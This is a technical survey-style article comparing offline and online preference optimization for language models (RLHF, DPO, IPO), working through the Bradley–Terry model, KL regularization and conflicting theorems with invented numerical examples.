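# Offline and Online Preference Optimization: Why the Theoretical Results Conflict

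## Preference data, reward models and the direct loss

Preference optimization is a stage of language model training. People, or another model standing in for them, compare two responses to the same prompt, and the developer then trains the language model to produce more responses like the preferred one. This stage follows pretraining on a large body of text and usually also supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) places it after instruction tuning in current post-training and before reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check, and says it mostly shapes style and other preferences that are hard to quantify.

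Developers have two main ways to train a language model on preference comparisons. In two-stage reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they fit a separate reward model to the comparisons, then train the language model on its own responses, scored by the reward model. In direct preference optimization (DPO), they fit the language model directly to the comparisons, without generating responses during training. Both methods derive from the same mathematical objective and can use the same comparisons.

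Theoretical results conflict on whether the two methods are equivalent. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) presented DPO as an exact solution of the RLHF problem. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) proves that under idealized assumptions the two methods return the same policy, however few comparisons there are. But *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) proves that the offline method needs a stronger condition on its data, and *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2026) proves that either method can beat the other. Unless one of the proofs is wrong, the results must differ in their assumptions or in what counts as "the same". Finding those differences requires looking at the common set-up in some detail.

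### Policies and pairs

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the probability of a whole response is the product of its token probabilities. Most of the theory treats the whole response as a single choice. Song and colleagues consider this reasonable because generating a token only adds it to the text so far. The model is then a policy, π(y|x), which gives the probability of each possible response y to a prompt x. Training should keep this policy close to a fixed reference policy, π_ref, which is normally the model that supervised fine-tuning produced.

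A preference pair consists of a prompt, a winning response y_w and a losing response y_l. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, give the example of a student who asks how to answer a professor's email about a late assignment. A polite apology with a new deadline wins, and the advice to say "you were busy" loses. The label records only which response won, not by how much it won or whether either response was good.

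In the textbook version, both responses come from the reference policy. In practice, developers often reuse a public dataset that another model generated. Rafailov and colleagues address this by first fine-tuning the reference policy on the winning responses, which reduces the difference between that policy and the source of the data but may not eliminate it.

### The Bradley–Terry model

To get from wins and losses to a score, nearly all of this theory uses a model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons. It gives each response a hidden reward r*(x, y), and the probability that one response beats another depends only on the difference between their rewards:

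$$p^*(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r^*(x,y_1) - r^*(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Equal rewards give a 50% win rate. A reward difference of 1 gives 73%, 2 gives 88%, and 3 gives 95%. Zeng and colleagues trace the formula to the economics of choice, where it follows from assuming that a rater perceives each reward with a random error drawn from the Gumbel, a bell-like distribution.

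Since only differences matter, adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt changes no prediction. Comparisons therefore cannot determine the absolute level of the reward, which is convenient for DPO. A drawback is that no finite difference gives a win rate of 100%, so if every label for a pair favors the same response, the best-fitting difference is infinite.

The model also rules out cycles, which pooled human data can contain. Zeng and colleagues construct an example with three raters, each of whom ranks three responses consistently. By two votes to one, the raters prefer the first response to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first. No assignment of rewards reproduces these preferences. Swamy and colleagues concede in a footnote that the model's assumption is unreasonable for labels pooled across raters, but they adopt it for most of their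 paper, as almost everyone does. DPO drops the reward model but still makes this assumption. As the statistical survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out, DPO keeps both the single hidden score and the Bradley–Terry link.

### The objective and its optimum

Maximizing reward alone would push the policy toward whichever responses score highest, including ones on which a fitted reward model is simply wrong. Both methods therefore start from a compromise, the regularized value:

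$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot|x)}[r^*(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot|x)\big)\Big].$$

The KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence term is the average of log π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) over the policy's own responses. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they diverge. The positive number β sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the reference.

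This problem has an exact solution, and a few lines of algebra produce it. Fix one prompt and drop x from the notation. Putting the reward inside the logarithm gives

$$J(\pi) = -\beta \sum_y \pi(y)\,\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r^*(y)/\beta}}.$$

The denominator looks like a probability distribution, except that it does not sum to one. Call its sum Z, the normalizer, and divide by it:

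$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r^*(y)/\beta}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r^*(y)/\beta}.$$

Substituting π* back in leaves

$$J(\pi) = \beta\log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

Z does not depend on the policy, and a KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when its two arguments are identical. So π* is the unique best policy, and any other policy's objective value is lower by exactly β times its KL divergence from π*.

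The table shows how this works in an invented case with three possible responses. Its numbers, and the later calculations that use them, do not come from any paper.

| Response | Reference probability | Reward | Optimum, β = 5 | Optimum, β = 1 | Optimum, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 0 | 54% | 28% | 7% |
| B | 30% | 1 | 33% | 38% | 27% |
| C | 10% | 2 | 13% | 34% | 66% |

As β decreases, the policy goes from staying close to the reference policy to putting nearly all its probability on the response with the highest reward. At the intermediate value β = 1, B ends up more likely than C even though C has the higher reward, because B is three times as likely as C under the reference policy. A response with zero probability under the reference policy keeps zero probability at every β, because the formula multiplies by the reference probability.

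### Two-stage RLHF

The formula for π* can't be applied directly, because the true reward is unknown and Z is a sum over every text the model could write. Two-stage RLHF deals with these problems one after the other.

It begins with the supervised fine-tuned model, which generates pairs of responses for raters to label. The developer then trains the reward model, usually a copy of the fine-tuned model whose output layer gives one number for a whole response instead of probabilities for the next token. Training minimizes

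$$-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

on average over the dataset, which is maximum likelihood under Bradley–Terry. The reward model need not match the policy in size: Shi and colleagues cite an early OpenAI system that paired a reward model of 6 billion parameters with a policy of 175 billion.

The next stage is reinforcement learning. The current policy writes a response to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and the training program subtracts β log π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) from the score. The update makes responses with high totals more likely and those with low totals less likely. The updated policy then writes new responses, and the process repeats. The method needs reinforcement learning because picking a token is a discrete step, which rules out ordinary gradient descent through the text. The standard algorithm has been proximal policy optimization (PPO), which keeps each update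 small and trains another network, the critic, to estimate how well a partial response will score. The method takes a lot of compute and memory because it generates text throughout training and keeps several large models loaded. The raters finished their work before this stage began, so training on the new responses adds no new human judgements.

### DPO: solving for the reward

Rafailov and colleagues' idea was to read the formula for π* backwards. It normally takes a reward and returns the best policy. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward for which a given policy is best:

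$$r^*(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)} + \beta\log Z(x).$$

The normalizer is still there and still impossible to compute. But Bradley–Terry uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and β log Z(x) is the same in both, so it cancels:

$$p^*(y_1\succ y_2|x) = \sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_1|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1|x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_2|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2|x)}\right).$$

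The win rates now depend on policies alone. What remains is to put a trainable policy π_θ in the place of π* and fit it to the labels by maximum likelihood, as one would fit a reward model:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w|x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l|x)}\right)\right].$$

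The quantity β log π_θ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) is the policy's implicit reward. For the optimal policy at β = 1 in the table, it is −0.77 for A, 0.23 for B and 1.23 for C. These are the true rewards 0, 1 and 2, each reduced by log Z, so the differences between them are unchanged. Each training step raises the probability of the winner relative to the loser, with more weight on pairs in which the loser has the higher implicit reward. Rafailov and colleagues report that a version without this weighting could make the model degenerate.

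The change of variables loses no generality if the reference gives every response a probability above zero and the policy can be any distribution. Under these conditions, every reward function, up to a shift that depends only on the prompt, is provably the implicit reward of exactly one policy. A real network of fixed size doesn't meet the second condition, because it can't represent every distribution.

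Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, argue that the substitution in the derivation is valid only if the optimal policy gives the preferred response a higher probability than the other one. This condition fails when the reference policy favors the other response strongly enough, as it does for B and C at β = 1. However, the algebra does not depend on that condition. Bradley–Terry gives C a 73% win rate over B, and putting the optimal policy into the DPO formula also gives 73%. With unlimited labels on all three pairs, DPO would arrive at the same 28/38/34 split as two-stage RLHF, with B still more probable than C. Yang and colleagues have identified a property of the optimum that a developer may well dislike, but it does not distinguish the two methods, because they share that optimum.

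### IPO: a target instead of a push

Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, proposed another offline loss, identity preference optimization (IPO). For each pair it is

$$\left(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w|x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l|x)} - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2.$$

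DPO's loss always falls a little further when the gap between winner and loser widens. IPO's has a target, 1/(2β), and penalizes overshooting it.

The difference matters most when the labels for a pair all agree. Suppose two responses are equally likely under the reference and one always wins. DPO drives the loser's probability to zero for any β, because only an infinite reward difference fits a 100% win rate. IPO gives the winner a probability of σ(1/(2β)), about 62% at β = 1. Unanimous labels are common in small samples: a response that truly wins 80% of the time will win three comparisons out of three about half the time. But IPO maximizes the average probability of winning rather than the Bradley–Terry reward. Even with perfect data, it will therefore generally reach a different policy from DPO and two-stage RLHF, and theorems about DPO do not automatically carry over to it.

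### Two directions of KL

The KL divergence is not symmetric, and much of the later argument turns on which way round it goes:

$$\text{reverse: } \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}\right], \qquad \text{forward: } \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\left[\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}{\pi(y)}\right].$$

The regularized value contains the reverse KL, which is large when the policy often produces responses that the reference almost never would. Forward KL is large when the policy almost never produces responses that the reference produces often. These names follow Song and colleagues, but Zeng and colleagues call the reverse KL "forward".

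In another invented example, the reference gives three responses probabilities of 50%, 49.9% and 0.1%, and training moves the policy to 25%, 25% and 50%. Half the time, the policy now produces a response that the reference almost never would. The reverse KL is 2.76. The forward KL is only 0.69, because it averages over the reference's responses, and only 0.1% of those are the third one.

This is also why estimating the reverse KL requires samples from the policy during training. Ten responses from that policy would very likely include the third response several times. Ten from the reference would almost certainly miss it, and so would a dataset that the reference generated. *Better Estimation of the Kullback--Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* (2025) describes reweighting samples from a slightly outdated policy by the ratio of new to old probability. Here, however, the correction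 would depend on a response that appears once in a thousand draws and then receives a weight of five hundred. Reweighting also cannot recover a response that has zero probability under the old distribution.

The reverse KL is also easy to differentiate incorrectly. As *On numerical issues of divergences between nearly equal distributions* (2026) explains, it depends on the policy twice, through the log ratio and through the distribution that supplies the samples. Differentiating a sample estimate as if the samples were fixed omits the second dependence. If the estimate is the plain log ratio, the remaining gradient averages to zero and so does not pull the policy toward the reference. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025) identifies this kind of error in several open-source projects, which is a reason to treat experiments that claim to compare "the same" KL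 penalty with some care.

The two methods can be described by the directions of KL they minimize. Swamy and colleagues note that fitting a reward model by maximum likelihood minimizes a forward KL from the recorded labels to the model's predictions, and that the reinforcement-learning stage then minimizes a reverse KL from the policy to the optimum for that reward. DPO takes only a forward step, directly from labels to policy. Its derivation uses the reverse KL, but its training does not measure it.

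### The 2023 claim and the disputes since

Rafailov and colleagues concluded that DPO "implicitly optimizes the same objective as existing RLHF algorithms", and their experiments seemed to support this. In summarizing Reddit posts, with GPT-4 as judge, DPO's summaries beat human-written ones about 61% of the time and PPO's 57%. Human raters preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's in 58% of direct comparisons. The evidence on dialogue was weaker. The one PPO-trained model they tested did no better than the untuned base model, so they compared DPO with the best of 128 sampled responses instead. No model they tested exceeded 6 billion parameters. They left open how DPO would generalize beyond its training distribution, compared with an explicit reward model.

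Much of the later dispute concerns coverage, meaning how well the data distribution covers the responses of the policies one cares about. Song and colleagues' separation between the methods is a result about coverage. Coverage is closely tied to how the trained policy behaves on responses that appear in no comparison. If the data in the table compared only A with B, the DPO loss would fix the ratio of their probabilities but leave C free to take any share of the total. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues give a similar example for their own loss, in which infinitely many policies minimize it.

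The remaining disagreement is about sample efficiency. A reward model cannot contain more information about people's preferences than its training labels, and, as Swamy and colleagues stress, responses that the policy generates add none. By this argument, fitting a reward model first can only lose information. However, Shi and colleagues construct a task in which the true reward depends on only k of d features. They prove that with n comparisons, DPO's estimation error is at least of order d/n, while that of a reward model fitted to exploit the sparsity is roughly k log d/n.

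## Several meanings of "online" and of "better"

Song and colleagues count two-stage RLHF as an online method because the policy writes new responses during training. Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, call the same procedure "offline RLHF" because it collects no preference data during training. Both cite OpenAI's 2022 InstructGPT paper as an example. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, say it is unclear how to run PPO offline, since the algorithm is designed to use on-policy samples (responses drawn from the current policy). Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, though, refer to "offline PPO" as an existing method. These papers agree on what the procedures do, but they apply "online" and "offline" to different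 parts of them.

The meaning of "online" has two parts, where the responses come from and where the labels come from. *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives each its own column when comparing methods. It counts a reward model's scores as online feedback, even if the developer fitted that reward model to old comparisons. *RLHF Workflow* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) calls training offline if the learner cannot query a rater, or a stand-in for one, about new responses. So readers can't tell from the word "online" alone whether a theorem gives the learner extra labels.

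### Four uses of on-policy samples

In ordinary two-stage RLHF, a reward model fitted to the original comparisons scores the on-policy samples. The same scores can also be used to choose training pairs for DPO. Swamy and colleagues draw 25 responses to each prompt, rank them with the reward model, and use the top and bottom ones as winner and loser. Ranking 25 responses orders 300 pairs, or 3 million over 10,000 prompts, but adds no information about what people prefer. Tang and colleagues point out that this differs from most reinforcement learning, where the learner can try an action and observe its true reward, so the advantage of online training is unsurprising. It is much less clear why sampling should help when online and offline methods start from the same comparisons.

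Another procedure collects a new label for each new pair. Guo and colleagues sample two responses from the current policy, have a larger language model choose between them, and update the policy with the DPO loss. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) analyses a theoretical version in which an oracle supplies labels with exactly the true Bradley–Terry probabilities, so each label is new evidence about the true reward. An AI judge's labels are evidence about the judge's preferences, which only partly match the true reward. Guo and colleagues' judge, PaLM 2-L, agreed with human labels on 69% to 73% of pairs, depending on the task. They trained their offline DPO baseline on human labels and their online version on PaLM 2-L's, so that comparison changes the labeller as well as the responses.

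On-policy samples can also be useful without preference labels. Song and colleagues' hybrid method trains with DPO on the fixed comparisons and uses samples from the current policy only to estimate the reverse KL, which measures how far the policy has moved from the reference.

In the remaining procedure, the learner controls which responses are sampled. Fresh labels help little if the policy never produces the best response. Suppose that response has a probability of one in a million under the reference policy. Ten thousand pairs drawn from that policy will miss it 98% of the time, and the learner must then rely on generalizing from its labels on other responses. Xie and colleagues call plain sampling from the current policy "passive exploration" and prove that online DPO can fail in this way. Their alternative collects labels that compare a response from the current policy with one from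 the reference, and adds a term to the DPO loss that pushes probability away from the reference's responses.

Xiong and colleagues use two policies for this. The main policy optimizes the current reward estimate. The other, the "enhancer", favors responses whose rewards are most uncertain relative to the main policy's, with a limit on how far it can differ from the main policy. If the original data already cover the relevant responses, the reference policy can replace the enhancer. *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization* (2024) builds the same optimism into the reward model by favoring reward functions under which a high value is achievable.

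This kind of optimism makes sense only when someone labels the new responses. With a fixed reward model, seeking out uncertain responses would mostly find the reward model's mistakes. *Provably Mitigating Corruption, Overoptimization, and Verbosity Simultaneously in Offline and Online RLHF/DPO* (2025) presents a version of its method for each situation, and the two differ mainly in the sign of one term. The offline version penalizes responses that the data cover poorly, while the online version encourages the model to collect them.

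The table counts labels for a hypothetical developer who has 10,000 human comparisons and then draws 20,000 responses, or 10,000 pairs, during training.

| Procedure | Original labels | Labels computed by the fitted reward model | Fresh labels | Separate judgements in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO (no sampling) | 10,000 | 0 | 0 | 10,000 |
| Samples scored by the fitted reward model | 10,000 | 10,000 | 0 | 10,000 |
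| Samples with fresh labels | 10,000 | 0 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| Unlabelled samples, for the KL only | 10,000 | 0 | 0 | 10,000 |
| Samples chosen for uncertainty, with fresh labels | 10,000 | 0 | 10,000 | 20,000 |

If a method trained on 20,000 labels beats one trained on 10,000, the extra labels may explain the whole difference. A fairer test would also give the fresh-label methods 10,000 labels, 5,000 from the original comparisons and 5,000 from new ones. Deliberate exploration uses the same number of labels as plain sampling, but each label may be more informative.

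The count also assumes that the developer fitted the reward model to the same 10,000 comparisons, which is often false in practice. Dong and colleagues trained their substitute for human raters on a broad mixture of public preference datasets. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used an existing public reward model, Athene-RM-8B. Neither project collected new human labels during training, but the scores reflected many comparisons made elsewhere. Whether this favors the online method depends on the baseline. Lanchantin and colleagues' offline DPO run also learned from Athene's rankings of the starting model's responses, so both methods drew on the same source. If their baseline had been DPO on 10,000 human comparisons, the difference between the methods would have partly reflected the value of Athene's training data.

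### Between offline and online

Training can also be partly online. Lanchantin and colleagues measure how online it is by s, the number of updates between refreshes of the model that generates the responses. Fully online training has s = 1, and offline training, in which the starting model writes all the responses, has s = ∞. Their instruction-following runs last 1,500 updates, so 150 successive versions of the policy write the responses at s = 10, compared with 1,500 at s = 1. The number of labelled pairs can be the same in both cases, but at s = 10 the responses are more outdated when the policy learns from them.

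Iterative DPO is a coarser form of this, in which the policy trains on a whole dataset before generating the next one. Commercial projects that use human raters also have to work in rounds. Xiong and colleagues describe an about-weekly cycle at Anthropic and Meta in which, broadly, crowdworkers talked to the newest model and the developers added the resulting comparisons to their data. Meta's Llama 2 project started with 1.5 million public comparisons and kept them in the mixture throughout. Kim and colleagues concede in a footnote that batch methods like the one they analyze are, strictly speaking, only "partially online".

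Even "online DPO" refers to several algorithms. Kim and colleagues' version fits the policy to the newest batch alone. Xie and colleagues' version finds the policy that best fits all the pairs so far, while Guo and colleagues' version takes one gradient step on each batch before moving to the next.

The choice of reference policy also varies, and it has larger consequences. Xie and colleagues keep the reference fixed, Swamy and colleagues use whichever policy generated the data, and Lanchantin and colleagues try both a fixed reference and one that they update along with the generator. Xiong and colleagues observe that resetting the reference every round in effect optimizes the reward without the KL penalty, because the small steps permitted in each round add up. This happens quickly in the invented three-response case from the previous section. One exact round at β = 1 multiplies each reference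 probability by e^r and rescales. A second round from the new reference multiplies by e^r again, which gives the optimum for β = 0.5 under the original reference. Response C rises from 34% to 66%, although β stays at 1.

### Measures of success

The theorems of Song et al. and Xie et al. are about the regularized value, which is the average true reward minus the KL penalty. Only the optimal policy π\* maximizes it. A policy that always gives the best response has a lower regularized value, because π\* keeps some probability on other responses.

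Unregularized reward is the average r\* without the penalty. Xie and colleagues note that a guarantee for the regularized value becomes one for plain reward if β is small enough. If the best response has probability p under the reference, a policy that always gives it incurs a penalty of β log(1/p). Any policy within ε of the best regularized value must therefore have an average reward within ε + β log(1/p) of the maximum. For C, where p is 10%, the extra term is 2.3β. For a response of 50 tokens, each with a probability of one half, it is about 35β, so for realistic text β has to be very small for the two measures to be close.

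Kim and colleagues want to recover the whole optimal policy. They measure the error by KL(π\*‖π), or by the distance between the two policies' parameters, and argue that maximizing reward can hide a collapse onto a few responses. This KL has the opposite direction to the one in the regularized value, so it penalizes omitted responses much more heavily. If we remove A from the optimum at β = 1 in the invented case and rescale the remaining probabilities, the regularized value falls by only 0.33, but KL(π\*‖π) becomes infinite.

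A far easier goal is to find just the best response. Kang (2026), in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, defines "temperature-zero regret" as the true reward lost by taking the response that the fitted reward ranks highest:

$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[r^*(x,y^*) - r^*(x,\hat y)\big], \qquad y^*=\arg\max_y r^*(x,y), \quad \hat y=\arg\max_y \hat r(x,y).$$

Under this measure, the fitted reward r̂ scores perfectly if it ranks the best response first, even if every magnitude is wrong. This lets Kang prove much faster learning than the known guarantees for the regularized value, assuming a clear gap between the best response and the rest. The measure suits a system that samples many responses and returns the highest-scoring one, but not a chatbot that samples once from its policy. In the invented case at β = 1, such a chatbot would answer B more often than C.

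Experiments on real language models usually report a win rate, the share of prompts on which a judge prefers the policy's response to a baseline's. Tang and colleagues use a "golden" preference model as a stand-in for true preferences, while Swamy and colleagues use GPT-4o and check the result against their training objective. Win rates level off as responses improve. Under Bradley–Terry, a response with a reward 3 higher than the baseline's wins 95% of the time, and doubling that lead adds less than five percentage points.

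Which method does better also depends on the judge. Lanchantin and colleagues compared online DPO with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement-learning method that scores each response relative to others for the same prompt. On the benchmark ArenaHard, online DPO scored higher (62.8 to 59.1) when an older version of GPT-4 was the judge, but GRPO scored higher (54.3 to 50.4) when GPT-4o was. The 95% confidence intervals do not overlap in either comparison.

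The measures can disagree even when the true reward is known exactly. In the invented case, the cautious policy is the optimum for β = 5, so it stays close to the reference, and the greedy policy always answers C. The table shows how both score at β = 1, with a judge that follows the Bradley–Terry model.

| Measure | Cautious policy | Greedy policy | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regularized value | 0.59 | −0.30 | Cautious |
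| Average reward | 0.60 | 2.00 | Greedy |
| KL(π\*‖π) (lower is better) | 0.19 | Infinite | Cautious |
| Temperature-zero regret, using the implicit reward | 0 | 0 | Tie |
| Win rate against the reference | 52% | 80% | Greedy |

The untrained reference has a regularized value of 0.50, so by that measure the greedy policy is worse than no training at all, although it always gives the response that raters like best. This looks perverse if the penalty only guards against errors in a fitted reward, since the calculation uses the true reward. Xiong and colleagues defend the penalty by arguing that a generative model should also be varied and faithful to its original distribution, and that a policy which purely maximized a safety reward would tend to refuse every request. Someone who accepts that argument can prefer the cautious policy here, but the greedy policy will still score higher on a benchmark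 that counts wins.

Tang and colleagues avoid part of this problem by plotting win rate against KL from the reference. Two policies with the same KL receive the same penalty for any β, so regularized value and average reward rank them in the same order. The cautious and greedy policies have very different KLs, 0.01 and 2.3, so this reasoning does not apply to them.

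## When the offline and online methods provably agree

*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* compares two ways of training a policy on the same set of comparisons. Two-stage RLHF fits a reward model to the comparisons, then uses it to score everything the policy writes, without collecting fresh labels. The other method fits the policy to the comparisons directly. Swamy and colleagues show that, under their assumptions, the two-stage method has no advantage over the direct one.

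### One projection or two

The argument is geometric. Let Π be the set of policies the network can represent, and R the set of reward functions the reward model can represent. DPO projects the labels directly onto Π, meaning it finds the policy in Π whose predicted win rates are closest to the labels in forward KL. Two-stage RLHF projects the labels onto R in the same way, and then has to turn the resulting reward function into a policy in Π.

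That last step is also a projection. For a fitted reward r, let π_r be the best policy among all possible policies. As with the true reward, any other policy π falls short of π_r by β times KL(π‖π_r), so the reinforcement-learning stage searches for the member of Π closest to π_r in reverse KL. That member is π_r itself if Π contains it, in which case reinforcement learning only converts the reward into its optimal policy. Otherwise, the stage can only approximate π_r.

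### The theorem without a reference policy

Theorem 2.2 sets β = 1 and replaces the KL penalty with an entropy bonus H(π), which rewards the policy for spreading its probability. Every policy then defines a reward function, namely its own log-probability, log π(y|x). Write R(Π) for the set of all these functions. The key assumption is that R = R(Π), so the reward model and the policy can express exactly the same rewards. Define

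$$\hat\Pi_{\mathrm{MLE}} = \arg\max_{\pi\in\Pi} \sum_i \log\sigma\big(\log\pi(y_w^i|x^i) - \log\pi(y_l^i|x^i)\big),$$

$$\hat R = \arg\max_{r\in R} \sum_i \log\sigma\big(r(x^i,y_w^i) - r(x^i,y_l^i)\big),$$

$$\hat\Pi_{\mathrm{RLHF}} = \Big\{\arg\max_{\pi\in\Pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[\hat r(x,y)] + H(\pi)\ :\ \hat r\in\hat R\Big\}.$$

Swamy and colleagues prove in two steps that the first and third sets are equal. First, the two fits maximize the same function over the same set, so a policy π̂ is a best fit exactly when log π̂ is a best-fitting reward. Second, the reinforcement-learning stage turns the reward log π̂ into the policy proportional to e^(log π̂), which is π̂.

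The first step is that maximum likelihood gives the same answer however the model is written. Suppose a coin lands heads seven times in ten. Fitting the probability of heads gives 0.7. Fitting the log-odds gives about 0.85, which converts back to a probability of 0.7. A policy and its log-probability reward are likewise two ways of writing the same model.

The proof holds for any number of comparisons between any responses. If both methods were fit to the same ten bad labels, they would return the same bad policies.

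### Adding the reference

In Theorem 2.3, which restores the reference policy, the DPO optimum equals the plain maximum-likelihood policy multiplied by the reference and rescaled to sum to 1. In the invented example with responses A, B and C, the plain maximum-likelihood policy with unlimited labels is 9%, 24% and 67%. Multiplying by the reference probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% and rescaling gives 28%, 38% and 34%, the optimum for β = 1. Two-stage RLHF does this multiplication in its second stage, while DPO does it inside the loss.

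A network that can represent both the plain optimum and the reference may be unable to represent their product. The theorem therefore adds a realizability condition, which requires Π to contain every policy that maximizes either likelihood among all possible policies. For example, if the labels compare only A with B, a maximizing policy can give C any share of the total probability, and Π has to contain every such policy. Real comparisons cover a tiny fraction of possible texts, so the condition comes close to requiring that Π contain every policy.

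Shi and colleagues avoid this by matching the reward class to DPO's implicit rewards, β log π/π_ref, instead of to log π, and ignoring shifts that are constant for a prompt. Their Proposition 6 then shows that the two methods perform equally well even if neither class contains the truth. The reasoning is the same as for Theorem 2.2, because both methods again maximize the same function over the same set, and the reinforcement-learning stage converts each implicit reward back into the policy it came from. They state the result for unlimited data, but this reasoning also works for a fixed dataset.

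### Agreement on the right answer

Proposition 1 of Shi and colleagues gives conditions under which two-stage RLHF and DPO agree and are both right, though two methods can also agree when both are wrong. It assumes unlimited comparisons between responses drawn from the reference policy, a reward class that contains the true reward r\*, and a policy class that contains the optimal policy π\*. Under these assumptions, two-stage RLHF recovers r\* up to a shift and maximizes the correct objective, while π\* minimizes the DPO loss. Both methods therefore reach the highest possible regularized value. The reward and policy classes need not match, because each method reaches the correct solution independently. In this setting, Rafailov and colleagues were justified in writing that DPO trains a model "without reinforcement learning or loss of generality".

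With limited data there is a simple model in which the methods also need equally many samples. It treats a whole response as one choice and gives it a feature vector ψ(y). The reward model is βθ·ψ(y), and the policy is proportional to π_ref(y)·e^(θ·ψ(y)). The policy's implicit reward is then

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)} = \beta\,\theta\cdot\psi(y) - \beta\log Z_\theta,$$

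and the last term cancels in any comparison. Shi and colleagues conclude that the two methods have the same optimal θ and the same sample complexity. The agreement in fact goes further, because the two losses are equal at every θ. Gradient descent from the same starting point would take the same steps. To separate the methods, Shi and colleagues turn to responses of two tokens with a separate prediction for each.

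*Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) seems to contradict this. It also studies linear rewards and single-step policies, but with n comparisons the statistical error is of order √(d_R/n) for two-stage RLHF and d_P/(βn) for DPO, where d_R and d_P are the numbers of reward and policy features. Both methods have a further error term, of order β times the KL divergence of the best policy from the reference, because the paper measures plain reward while the methods maximize the regularized value.

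The two rates coincide if d_R = d_P and β is about √(d_P/n). With 100 features and 10,000 comparisons, that β is about 0.1, and at β = 1 the DPO rate is ten times smaller. But if the two sets of features are the same and the reference belongs to the policy class, the methods fit the same predictions. Leaving aside limits on parameter size, they then return the same policy and so have the same error. The difference between the rates must therefore come from how the paper derives its bounds or from the conditions attached to them, and is not evidence for DPO.

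### What happens when a premise fails

| Premise | Theorem 2.2 | Theorem 2.3 | Proposition 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimization | Exact | Exact | Exact |
| Comparisons | Any fixed set | Any fixed set | Unlimited, drawn from the reference |
| Matching classes | Required | Required | Not required |
| Realizability | Not required | Π contains every best fit to the labels | The classes contain r\* and π\* |
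| Reference | None | Positive for every response | Positive for every response |

Sharing an optimum guarantees that the two methods produce the same policy only if both are optimized exactly. If training stops earlier, they may be at different distances from that optimum, even after the same number of steps. Nika and colleagues bound these distances for particular algorithms. With 10,000 comparisons and β = 0.1, their bound on DPO's remaining optimization error takes about 100,000 steps to fall by a factor of e (about 2.7), while the slower part of the RLHF bound takes about 10,000. These are upper bounds, so they do not prove that DPO is slower.

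There may also be no optimum, because unanimous labels require an infinite reward difference. If each pair has one label, the labels contain no cycles, and the model is flexible enough to fit them all, then both sets of optima are empty. The theorem is still true, but it doesn't apply to the policy a developer gets by stopping training early.

**Matching classes.** Using the same network for the reward model and the policy does not guarantee that their classes match. A reward model scores a finished response directly, while a policy's log-probability is a sum of next-token terms, each normalized over the whole vocabulary. When the classes differ, the offline and online methods search different sets and need not reach the same policy. In the bounds of Nika and colleagues, if the policy needs four times as many features as the reward, DPO has twice the statistical error of RLHF at β = √(d_P/n).

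Theorem 2.2 and Proposition 6 do not assume realizability, but Proposition 1 depends entirely on it. Shi and colleagues construct cases in which only one of the two classes contains the truth and the method relying on the other class does strictly worse.

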